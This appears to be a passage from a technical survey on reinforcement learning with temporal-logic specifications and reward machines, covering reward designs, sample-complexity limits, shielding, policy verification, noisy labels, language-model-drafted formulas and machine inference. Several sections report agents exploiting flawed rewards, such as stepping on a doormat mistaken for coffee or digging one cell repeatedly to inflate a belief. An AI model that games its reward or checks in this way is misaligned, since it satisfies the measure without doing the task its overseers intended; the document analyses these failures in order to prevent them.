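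Shao and Kwiatkowska, in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, use automata of this kind, called limit-deterministic. Guesses occur only in the initial part of the automaton or on the transitions out of it, and the part with the accepting states is deterministic. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The agent therefore learns both how to reach a and when to commit to staying there.

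Leaving the guesses to the agent doesn't work with every automaton. Suppose an automaton must guess the result of a coin toss beforehand and accepts only if the guess is right. One of the two guesses is always right, so the automaton accepts every run. But an agent that must guess before the toss is right only half the time, so the highest probability of acceptance in the product is 0.5 instead of 1. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if it never lowers the probability in this way. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, and suitable limit-deterministic automata are a popular choice.

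With a good automaton, the endless task becomes one of reaching a region of the product where the agent can stay forever and keep taking accepting transitions. Once there, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1.

### Rewards for accepting transitions

The obvious reward is a fixed amount for each accepting transition, with ordinary discounting. This favours policies that take such transitions early and often, whereas the formula requires only that they never stop. A better design discounts only on the steps that give a reward. Each accepting transition gives r and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − r, and other steps have no discount. A run with n accepting transitions then earns

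r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions earns exactly 1, however long the agent takes between them. Alur and colleagues describe an equivalent construction without discounting. After each accepting transition, the run ends in a special success state with probability r, so the chance of reaching it within n accepting transitions is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals the discounted reward for those transitions.

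The flaw is that runs that violate the formula also earn reward. With r = 0.1, a policy that always takes ten accepting transitions and then gets stuck earns 0.65, more than a policy that satisfies the formula in 60% of runs and earns nothing in the rest. With r = 0.01, the ten transitions earn only about 0.1, so the better policy has the higher return. But suppose a patrolling robot has a one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck on each round. It is certain to get stuck eventually, yet with r = 0.01 its return is about 0.9999. To make the return low, r must be well below one in a million.

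For every environment and formula, if r is small enough, the best policy for the reward is also the best for the formula. Alur and colleagues point out that how small r must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. In practice, people choose a very small value and hope it is small enough.

Shao and Kwiatkowska reduce the problem by counting accepting transitions up to a limit K and giving smaller rewards for the early ones. In their example grid, accepting cells near the start lead to a dead end, while the right route passes through a gate that opens only some of the time. With K = 10, the agent earns very little from the cells near the start, which encourages it to explore further. They also derive tighter bounds on the reward parameters, although these still depend on the environment.

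Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, use automata with several accepting sets, each of which a run must visit infinitely often. This keeps the automaton smaller, which they found made agents learn faster. They guarantee the maximal satisfaction probability under certain assumptions, and propose the same kind of discounting, applied only on steps with a positive reward.

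### Averaging the rewards

Another option is to replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. A machine for reaching a goal then gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent reaches it. The average tends to 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and is 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success and doesn't depend on how quickly the agent succeeds. For a safety task, the machine gives 1 on every step until the first violation. Alur and colleagues prove that both machines preserve optimal policies in every environment.

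They also prove that this approach fails for G F b if the machine reads only labels. Consider a machine that gives 1 for each b. One policy has a 90% chance of reaching a place where b holds at every step and a 10% chance of getting stuck. Another is certain to reach a place where b holds at every hundredth step. Only the second policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, but its average reward is 0.01 and the other's is 0.9. Every other machine has a similar flaw because it has finitely many states, so b can be made so rare that the average reward is close to what the machine gives when b never happens.

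Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) showed that it can. Its machine reads environment transitions and records all those seen so far in the product. From these it computes regions where the agent can stay and satisfy the formula by taking a fixed action in each state. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a region and follows these actions. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop, unless the agent later discovers new transitions. For every LTL formula, a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability, and a policy within ε of the highest average reward is within ε of the highest probability.

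The drawback is the machine's size. With 100 cells, four automaton states and four actions, the product has 1,600 combinations of state and action. If the machine recorded only which of these the agent had tried, there would already be 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible records, or about 10⁴⁸¹. If the possible transitions are known in advance, even without their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

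The same paper gives an algorithm for learning from such a machine. In round k, the algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, and it solves each problem more accurately than the last. With probability 1, every policy it returns from some round on is optimal, but the algorithm doesn't indicate when it has reached that round. This result settled another question that Alur and colleagues had left open, whether any algorithm can learn LTL tasks in the limit without knowing the environment.

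### Why no number of samples is enough

Engineers usually want to know how long to train. An algorithm is PAC ("probably approximately correct") if its policy is nearly optimal with high probability after a certain number of samples. This number may depend on the size of the environment, the tolerance and the required confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety specifications.

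The proof compares environments that an agent can't tell apart. Suppose a robot must never break a decoration. It starts in room 1 and can either stay there or move to room 2, which it can't leave.

| Environment | Risk per step in room 1 | Risk per step in room 2 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | x | stay in room 1 |
| B | x | 0 | move to room 2 at once |

However small x is, a robot that stays in the risky room forever will break a decoration with probability 1. No policy can be nearly optimal in both environments, because a robot that does well in A must have a high probability of staying in room 1 forever, and it then has the same high probability of failing in B.

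Suppose an algorithm could guarantee, after 10,000 samples, a policy within 0.1 of the best with probability 0.9. Let x be one in a million. The probability that no decoration breaks in all 10,000 samples is at least 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. In that case, the robot's experience could equally have come from a third environment where both rooms are safe. There, the algorithm would have to return a policy that is good for A with probability at least 0.89, and one that is good for B with probability at least 0.89. That is impossible, because no policy is good for both. More samples don't help, since a smaller x leads to the same contradiction.

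Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, found exactly which formulas have PAC algorithms. They are the formulas for which some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies them, such as a ∧ X a. Even F goal is excluded, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal yet may still do so. For all excluded formulas, there are environments in which any algorithm needs at least

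log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure and p is the probability of one crucial transition. With δ = 0.1, this is about 160 samples if p is 1%, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Existing algorithms showed the same dependence in their experiments. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the agents needed far more samples to learn a near-optimal policy 90% of the time.

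A translation that also changes the environment, for instance by adding states or random moves, doesn't avoid the problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation that takes at most one real step at a time can turn safety into discounted rewards so that nearly optimal policies for the reward are always nearly optimal for the specification.

### Fixing the number of steps

The simplest solution is to judge the agent only on its first H steps. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a reward of 1 at step H if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. Every successful run receives its reward at the same time, so discounting scales all returns equally and no longer favours hasty policies. PAC algorithms also exist for this setting, because the first H steps always determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

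Many experiments with reward machines already limit the length of an episode, but they usually give the reward as soon as the agent succeeds, so discounting still favours speed. Withholding the reward until step H removes this preference, but the agent has to wait longer for feedback. It may also need to observe how many steps remain, which can multiply the size of its Q-table by H.

A short limit can change which policy is best. In the example with the gamble and the waiting room, let ε be 0.01. Within 50 steps, waiting succeeds with probability 0.39, so gambling is better. Within 100 steps, waiting succeeds with probability 0.63. The agent also has no reason to protect a decoration after step H.

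### Discounting the formula

Discounting can also be part of the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, by Alur, Bastani and colleagues, applies discounted LTL to learning. In this logic, a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run instead of being true or false. If λ is the discount factor and p first becomes true at position n, "eventually p" has the value λⁿ. If p first becomes false at position n, "always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ. "And" takes the minimum of two values and "or" takes the maximum.

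PAC algorithms exist for this logic. If all the operators in a formula have the same discount factor λ, a finite reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly. A finite machine isn't always enough when the discount factors differ, because the best policy may need memory of an unlimited number of steps.

The drawback is that the formulas no longer have their usual meaning. "Always p, and eventually not p" is a contradiction in LTL, but in discounted LTL its value can be about 0.5. With λ = 0.99, the best policy keeps p true for about 69 steps and then makes it false.

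The earlier problems also remain, although they no longer count as errors. The expected value of "eventually goal" is the discounted reward for reaching the goal, so an impatient agent still takes risks to reach it sooner. In the two-room example, a one-in-a-million risk at each step lowers the value of "never break a decoration" by only about 0.0001 when λ is 0.99. Both rooms are therefore nearly optimal, even though the robot is certain to break a decoration eventually in one of them. Discounted LTL suits people who care less about later events, but it doesn't guarantee a high probability of satisfying the original formula.

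### Learning in one endless run

Kazemi and colleagues use average rewards for an agent that learns in a single run without resets. Their method adapts Q-learning by replacing the discount with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. The correction to each table entry is proportional to

r − r̄ + max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

This converges if the agent can get from every state to every other. The product MDP may not have this property even if the environment does, because the automaton may enter a state that it can't leave. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct a reward machine that preserves the property. They can do this for "absolute liveness" formulas, such as G F a, which stay true of a run when any finite sequence of events is added to its start. Since the beginning of the run doesn't matter for these formulas, a machine that restarts partway through still gives the right answer.

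In experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in the setting without resets, including cases where earlier methods failed because the product had states the agent couldn't leave. It can also maximise a second reward, such as energy saved, among the policies that satisfy the formula.

Safety formulas are not in this class. Replacing any formula φ with F φ gives a formula in the class, but this weakens the requirement. "Never break a decoration" becomes "from some point on, never break another", which allows any finite number of breakages. The method also assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. The main proofs require every state to be reachable from every other, and the extended version allows exceptions only for states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

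### Knowing the smallest probability

PAC algorithms become possible again with a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Suppose any nonzero risk in the two-room example is at least 1% per step. If the robot spends 299 steps in a room without breaking anything, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the room is perfectly safe. Jothimurugan and colleagues list other kinds of knowledge that help, such as which transitions are possible or how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour.

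Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, replace this knowledge with a series of guesses. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough samples that, if the guess is right, its policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best, except with probability 1/2ᵏ. The proof has three steps:

1. The guesses keep shrinking, so from some stage on they are all correct.
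2. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies without memory. There is therefore a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap, a nearly optimal policy must be optimal.
3. The failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

From some stage on, all the policies are therefore optimal. The theorem in the 2024 paper on average rewards also states that the policies are optimal from some round on, but Palasamudram and colleagues describe that result as showing only that the policies' values approach the optimum, and they consider their own stronger. The newer work's advances are that it relates the stage from which the policies are optimal to properties of the environment and tests an implementation.

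For an environment with 10 states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the worst-case lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which the tolerance reaches only after more than 190 stages. In tests on nine standard problems, a version with practical adjustments typically reached its final success rate by stage 2. One of these problems is uninformative, because even the best policy has a success probability of 0. In another, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability, which provide the evidence of optimality, began to converge only around stage 16.

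### What a guarantee applies to

Most theorems about reward machines show that an optimal policy for the machine is also optimal for the specification, whether or not any algorithm finds it. Convergence theorems add that the learner eventually reaches such a policy, and PAC theorems bound the number of samples it needs to get close to one with high probability. None of these guarantees covers a neural network whose training was stopped after, say, 10 million steps.

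Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often during training, including the actions that break decorations. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot that met the requirement would repeatedly violate its safety specification while learning to satisfy it.

One remedy is a shield, a program that blocks actions when their estimated risk is too high. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield must estimate them while the agent explores. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three types of estimate: a single best estimate, an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence, and an interval that starts from a prior guess and is updated with each batch of data. All three converge to the true probabilities, but only the confidence interval gives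 a guarantee after a finite amount of data.

That guarantee is cautious. The interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average by √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) after n samples. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the upper bound on an action's risk is still about 4% after 1,000 harmless tries. A shield with a 1% risk limit would have to keep blocking the action, so the agent couldn't collect the samples needed to show that it is safe.

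### Checking the trained policy

Verifying a policy after training avoids several of these problems. The check compares the policy with the formula and ignores the reward, so it is valid even if γ was too low, r was too large or training stopped too early. Shao and Kwiatkowska do this with PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. Once the policy is fixed, the product MDP has no choices left. PRISM finds the regions that a run can't leave, checks which of them contain accepting states, and computes the probability of reaching one of those.

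The result is the policy's exact satisfaction probability, even for endless tasks. It doesn't show whether a better policy exists, but PRISM can compute the best possible probability from the same model. PRISM requires the transition probabilities, so it is well suited to comparing learning algorithms in known test environments, as Shao and Kwiatkowska do, but less useful for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

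Without a model, one can instead estimate the success probability by running the policy many times and counting the successes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the environment or the kind of policy. This works for any specification that can be decided within a finite episode. It does not work for a task such as G F a, because no finite run is enough to confirm success.

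## Errors in the formula and in the labels

Counting successful runs is a good check only if someone can tell which runs succeeded. If the same faulty coffee detector labels both the training runs and the test runs, a robot that delivers nothing can pass the test. A mistake in the formula also goes undetected, because the machine, the training and the model checker all use that formula. Synthesis preserves errors in its inputs, so wrong labels and formulas can do as much harm as the wrong abstractions described earlier.

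### How label errors add up

Suppose a detector wrongly reports coffee on 1% of the steps on which there is none. One false report moves the reward machine for the coffee task from u₀ to u₁, and it cannot return. The agent then walks to the office without coffee and receives a reward of 1. Over 50 steps, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A false report of a decoration is just as harmful, since it moves the machine to u₂ permanently. If both detectors have the same error rate, the probability of at least one false report from either rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

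Missed events do less damage than false reports. The task has only two events to detect, so a 1% chance of missing each one gives about a 2% chance of missing at least one. Even with ten required events, the chance is below 10%. Episode length matters more than the number of stages in the task, because every step is another opportunity for a false report.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured this effect on an 8 × 8 grid where an agent had to visit six coloured shapes, with red before blue and blue before green. They flipped each label at random with a probability of 0.5%, 2% or 5%, and the machine's state became wrong in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes, respectively. These rates are close to the 14%, 45% and 79% expected if each episode contained 30 labels whose errors mattered.

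Rare events make a detector less trustworthy than its error rate suggests. In an example from Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, 2 of the 108 cells in the office world hold coffee. The sensor fires in 99% of the cells with coffee and stays silent in 99% of those without. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that there really is coffee when the sensor fires is

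0.99 · 2 / (0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 106) ≈ 0.65

About one report in three is therefore false.

If the training rewards depend on a detector, consistent errors are worse than random ones, which vary from run to run. For example, if the detector always mistakes a brown doormat for coffee, and the doormat is closer to the office than the coffee is, the best policy under the reward machine is to step on the doormat and walk to the office.

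### Estimating the machine's state

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares three ways to track the machine without reliable labels. The agent receives correct rewards during training but has to act on its own estimate of the machine's state. In the main example, a robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain worthless pyrite. The robot can't reliably tell gold from pyrite and has only the probability that each cell contains gold.

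- The **naive** method treats the most likely label as true. One pyrite cell has a probability of 0.6, so the robot digs there, considers itself successful and goes to the depot for nothing.
- **Independent belief updating** (IBU) keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every label as new evidence. If the robot digs in a cell with a probability of 0.3, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. After a second dig in the same cell it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten digs it is 0.97. The correct value is still 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The trained robot exploits this by digging in the same place repeatedly.
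- **Temporal dependency modelling** (TDM) predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings share the same error. The robot learns to dig in several different cells.

With an ideal detector, every method can be exactly right if the agent observes the environment's full state, but only TDM can be if the agent observes just part of it. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the machine moves permanently to a new state if it is true. IBU gives the old and new states a probability of 0.5 each. If the agent then learns that the fact was false, IBU can't correct this belief, because the machine has no transition back to the old state.

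The other experiments used two grid worlds with images and a simulated robot car, with eight runs for each method. TDM learned about as fast and as well as an agent with perfect labels, while an agent with a recurrent network and no reward machine made little progress. The other two methods, naive and IBU, sometimes failed. In a driving task, the naive agent often reversed through red lights, which it couldn't see because its only camera faced forward. In a cleaning task, the IBU agent often stayed in the hall, where its belief that the kitchen was clean kept growing.

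However, TDM needs its own training data. Li and colleagues trained its networks on 2,000 episodes per environment, with the correct labels and machine states. A new formula produces a new machine, which needs a new predictor, so TDM makes automatic synthesis less convenient.

### Adding facts about the environment

Parac and Ardon keep a separate detector for each proposition but use more knowledge when they combine the reports. Let σ̃ be the reported label and σ the true one. The weight of a move from machine state u to u′ is

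Σ_σ P(σ | u) · 1(t(u, σ) = u′) · P(σ̃ | σ)

The last factor contains the detector's error rates. The first is the prior probability of each true label in the current machine state. This prior can rule out impossible labels, such as a red object without a shape.

Suppose the task is to reach something red, and each detector catches 90% of true events and fires falsely 5% of the time. The probability that the agent has finished is only about 6% if the detectors report "red" without a shape, but 84% if they report "red" and "circle". The naive method would count the task as finished in both cases.

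The next table gives success rates for the task with six shapes, averaged over five training runs.

| Labels flipped | Naive | IBU | With the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

IBU did worse than ignoring the uncertainty. Even the best method failed in almost half of the episodes at a 5% error rate. That method also depends on the error rate it is set to assume. When Parac and Ardon set this to 10% instead of the true 5%, success fell to zero, although assuming half the true rate did no harm. Because the flips were independent, this test doesn't cover the repeated, linked errors that misled the gold-mining robot.

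### Learning the labels

When no detector exists, someone has to build or train one. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns it from hand-labelled runs. Parac and Ardon instead ask Gemma-4-31B, a model that handles both text and images, whether each proposition holds in an image. On the coloured grid, 99.6% of its labels were correct, but because the events were rare, about one in 18 of its positive reports was false. A small network trained on these labels made almost no errors, perhaps because the mistakes in the labels followed no consistent pattern. Agents using this network learned as well as agents using a detector trained on correct labels.

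A harder test used a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube. The model recognised locks and the cube's position with at least 97% accuracy, but its accuracy was 75% for an open drawer and only 59% for an open window.

| Task | Naive | IBU | With the prior | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
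| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

Knowledge of the environment compensated for bad labels in every task except the one that required recognising a closed drawer and window. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same rewards, so the labels weren't the only obstacle. The prior also wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because the first two methods used machines without the extra states for unlocking. Parac and Ardon needed people to label some runs correctly so that they could measure the error rates.

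Neural reward machines learn labels from rewards instead. In the original version, the machine is known, and a neural network turns each observation into probabilities for the symbols the machine reads. Training adjusts the network until the machine predicts the rewards the agent receives. For example, if the agent receives a reward when it enters a cell, that cell is probably the office.

Dewidar and Umili (2025) also learn the machine in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. They replace its transitions and rewards with tables of probabilities, so that one training procedure can adjust everything. The agent observes the probabilities of the machine states. In small navigation tasks with coordinates or 64 × 64 images, it generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks. The difference was largest for tasks with things to avoid, where violations gave frequent negative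 rewards. They ran each setting five times and gave the program the number of symbols, five, in advance.

Rewards don't always determine the labels. In a task that requires coffee and mail in either order, swapping the two labels everywhere leaves every reward unchanged. But if the agent later used the swapped labels with a machine that requires only coffee, it would go to the mail instead. The method also requires correct rewards from another source, so it can't supply the missing detector for a machine built from a formula alone.

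### Wrong formulas and coarse formulas

Even perfect labels don't help if the formula describes the wrong task. Suppose a writer who wants coffee delivered to the office writes F c ∧ F o instead of F (c ∧ F o). The first formula requires both visits, in either order. In a corridor with the office at position 3 and coffee at 8, an agent that starts at 0 passes the office on its way to the coffee. It satisfies the formula at step 8 and has no reason to take the coffee back to the office. The machine is correct for the formula, as in the earlier example where a missing clause let the agent collect its reward repeatedly.

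The formula F bridge, by contrast, is correct but gives the agent no guidance. A program can sometimes improve such a coarse formula by observing where the agent fails, but it can't recognise a wrong formula without other information about what the writer meant.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that refines coarse specifications. It uses SpectRL, a language for combining tasks of the form "reach this region while staying within that one". A specification becomes a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are these tasks, and the agent learns a policy for each edge. If a policy's success rate is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples runs and tries changes to that edge, from the smallest to the largest. It keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold.

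| Change to the specification | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrink the target to the part that runs have reached | part of the target is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| forbid the area where runs have failed | the shortest route is dangerous | 30% | 75% |
| add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | the route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| keep only the starting points that lead to success | some starting points are hopeless | 40% | 80% |

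A fifth change adds a detour through another region in the graph, which made success possible in a test where the direct route was blocked. The gain in the last row of the table may partly reflect easier starting points, since an agent can't always choose where it begins.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that after any of these changes, every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. The reverse needn't hold. Forbidding the area around past failures, for example, can also block a good route through it, so the best policy for the new specification may be worse than the best policy for the old one. The theorem also doesn't help if the original formula is wrong. Any run that satisfies a refinement of F c ∧ F o also satisfies F c ∧ F o, but it may still not include a delivery.

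In randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%. It took 390 seconds on average, compared with 240 for the original method, because it trained policies for four to seven additional edges. AutoSpec therefore received more training, although the original method's success rate had stopped improving. With another learning algorithm, which spread its exploration over all the edges, AutoSpec failed on a similar map because it had no successful runs to learn from.

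The same limitation applies to F bridge. An agent that has never built a bridge provides no successful runs, and so no waypoint.

### Formulas drafted by language models

Language models can now write the formula or the reward machine from a description in plain English, but reported accuracy varies widely with the task. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English and Walker (2025) found that existing systems were nearly perfect on standard benchmarks, which test only logical structure, but struggled to connect the propositions to a particular environment. For example, a model may correctly produce "eventually p, then q" but choose the wrong proposition for p.

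*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translations that depend on context. Its system produced valid syntax in 93.7% of cases, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the intended ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, reached 14.7% and 15.4% when given five examples. Current models are much stronger, so these last two figures are weak evidence of how they would perform.

The system also checks that each formula has valid syntax, that some run can satisfy it, and that it isn't trivial. 86.2% of the formulas passed, but only 27.8% were right, so at least two thirds of those that passed were wrong. Such checks help catch nonsense, but they can't show whether a formula matches what its writer intended.

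*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports good results for most requirements with only a few examples in the prompt, but on one requirement several models often reversed the implication. For the instruction "if the alarm sounds, stop", the correct formula is G (alarm → stop). The reversed formula, G (stop → alarm), allows the agent to ignore every alarm. Both formulas are syntactically valid, satisfiable and non-trivial, but a single example run in which the alarm sounds and the agent keeps moving can tell them apart. English and Walker's benchmark includes sample runs for this kind of test.

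In *LTLGuard* (2026), constraining smaller models' output to LTL syntax during generation and supplying similar examples tended to improve semantic accuracy the most.

Language models have so far been more accurate at writing reward machines than formulas, though on simpler tasks. Parac and Ardon asked Gemma-4-31B to write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each. When the model also had to invent the propositions, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to an expert's machine on runs of up to 15 labels. The other six were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two transitions that applied to the same event. When an expert supplied the propositions, all 120 were correct.

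These results depended on splitting each task into independent parts. The model wrote one machine for each part, and a program combined the machines. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 were correct, and it failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps could be done in several orders. People also had to write detailed design rules and physical facts into the prompts, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, much as they write a planning domain. The success rates reported above come from agents trained with the expert's machines, so they don't measure the effect of errors in the model's drafts.

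*ARM-FM* (2025) also turns descriptions into reward machines. It gives the policy a numerical encoding of a text description of the current machine state, which helps the policy reuse skills. According to Parac and Ardon, *ARM-FM* builds the labelling function from the environment's source code. This avoids noisy labels in a simulator, but it wouldn't work in a real kitchen, which has no source code.

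Very little published work seems to use such rewards to train language-model agents. In RM-VLM, the language model writes reward machines and labels images, while a separate, much smaller network learns to act. Li and colleagues mention an earlier agent that used the naive method to follow LTL instructions in text-based games, but only with propositions it could observe.

### Inferring the machine from traces

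If nobody can write a specification, a program can learn a reward machine from recorded runs. Parac and colleagues do this with noisy labels. Their program records the probability of each proposition at every step and whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither. It then draws ten possible versions of each run and searches for a small machine that classifies them correctly. Because some versions contain false labels, the search may misclassify a few, with a penalty. When the machine's predictions disagree too often with the actual outcomes, the program learns a new one.

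In the office world, this worked about as well as a handwritten machine when 90% of the noisy sensor's reports were correct. A method that ignored noise did well with perfect labels but much worse with imperfect ones. When only 80% of reports were correct, the new method did well on sequences of three locations, worse on four, and much worse on five. If every report is correct with probability 0.8, all five are correct only 33% of the time, compared with 51% for three, so examples without errors become scarce. The search for a machine also accounted for up to 75% of training time on a four-location task.

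In one test with several noisy sensors, the inferred machine did better than the correct one. With the correct machine, the small probabilities of false "coffee" and "office" labels accumulated until the software ended the episode early. They accumulated more slowly with the inferred machine. A machine that fits noisy data well can therefore differ from the one that describes the task.

Translating a formula into a reward machine guarantees the right reward after every possible history, but a machine inferred from runs is guaranteed, at most, to agree with those runs. If none of them included a broken decoration, they provide no basis for a rule about decorations.

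Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, prove that their algorithm eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one if the episodes are long enough and the estimated labels are, from some point on, more likely right than wrong. Before that point, there may be no correct machine to find. For example, if the agent's map marks two neighbouring cells as the office but only one gives a reward, two runs with identical labels can earn different rewards, and no reward machine can reproduce both.

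*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses even less information. Its method observes only how an expert acts after different histories, without rewards or labels. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A program searches for labels and transitions that satisfy all such constraints. Histories of up to |S| · u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For 100 cells and four machine states, that is 1,600 steps.

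The result is only guaranteed to explain the expert's behaviour in that environment. In the earlier example, where the mail room stays locked until someone takes the coffee, the tasks "fetch mail" and "fetch coffee, then mail" give the same rewards on every possible run, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. In a building with an unlocked mail room, an agent with the "fetch mail" machine would leave the coffee behind.
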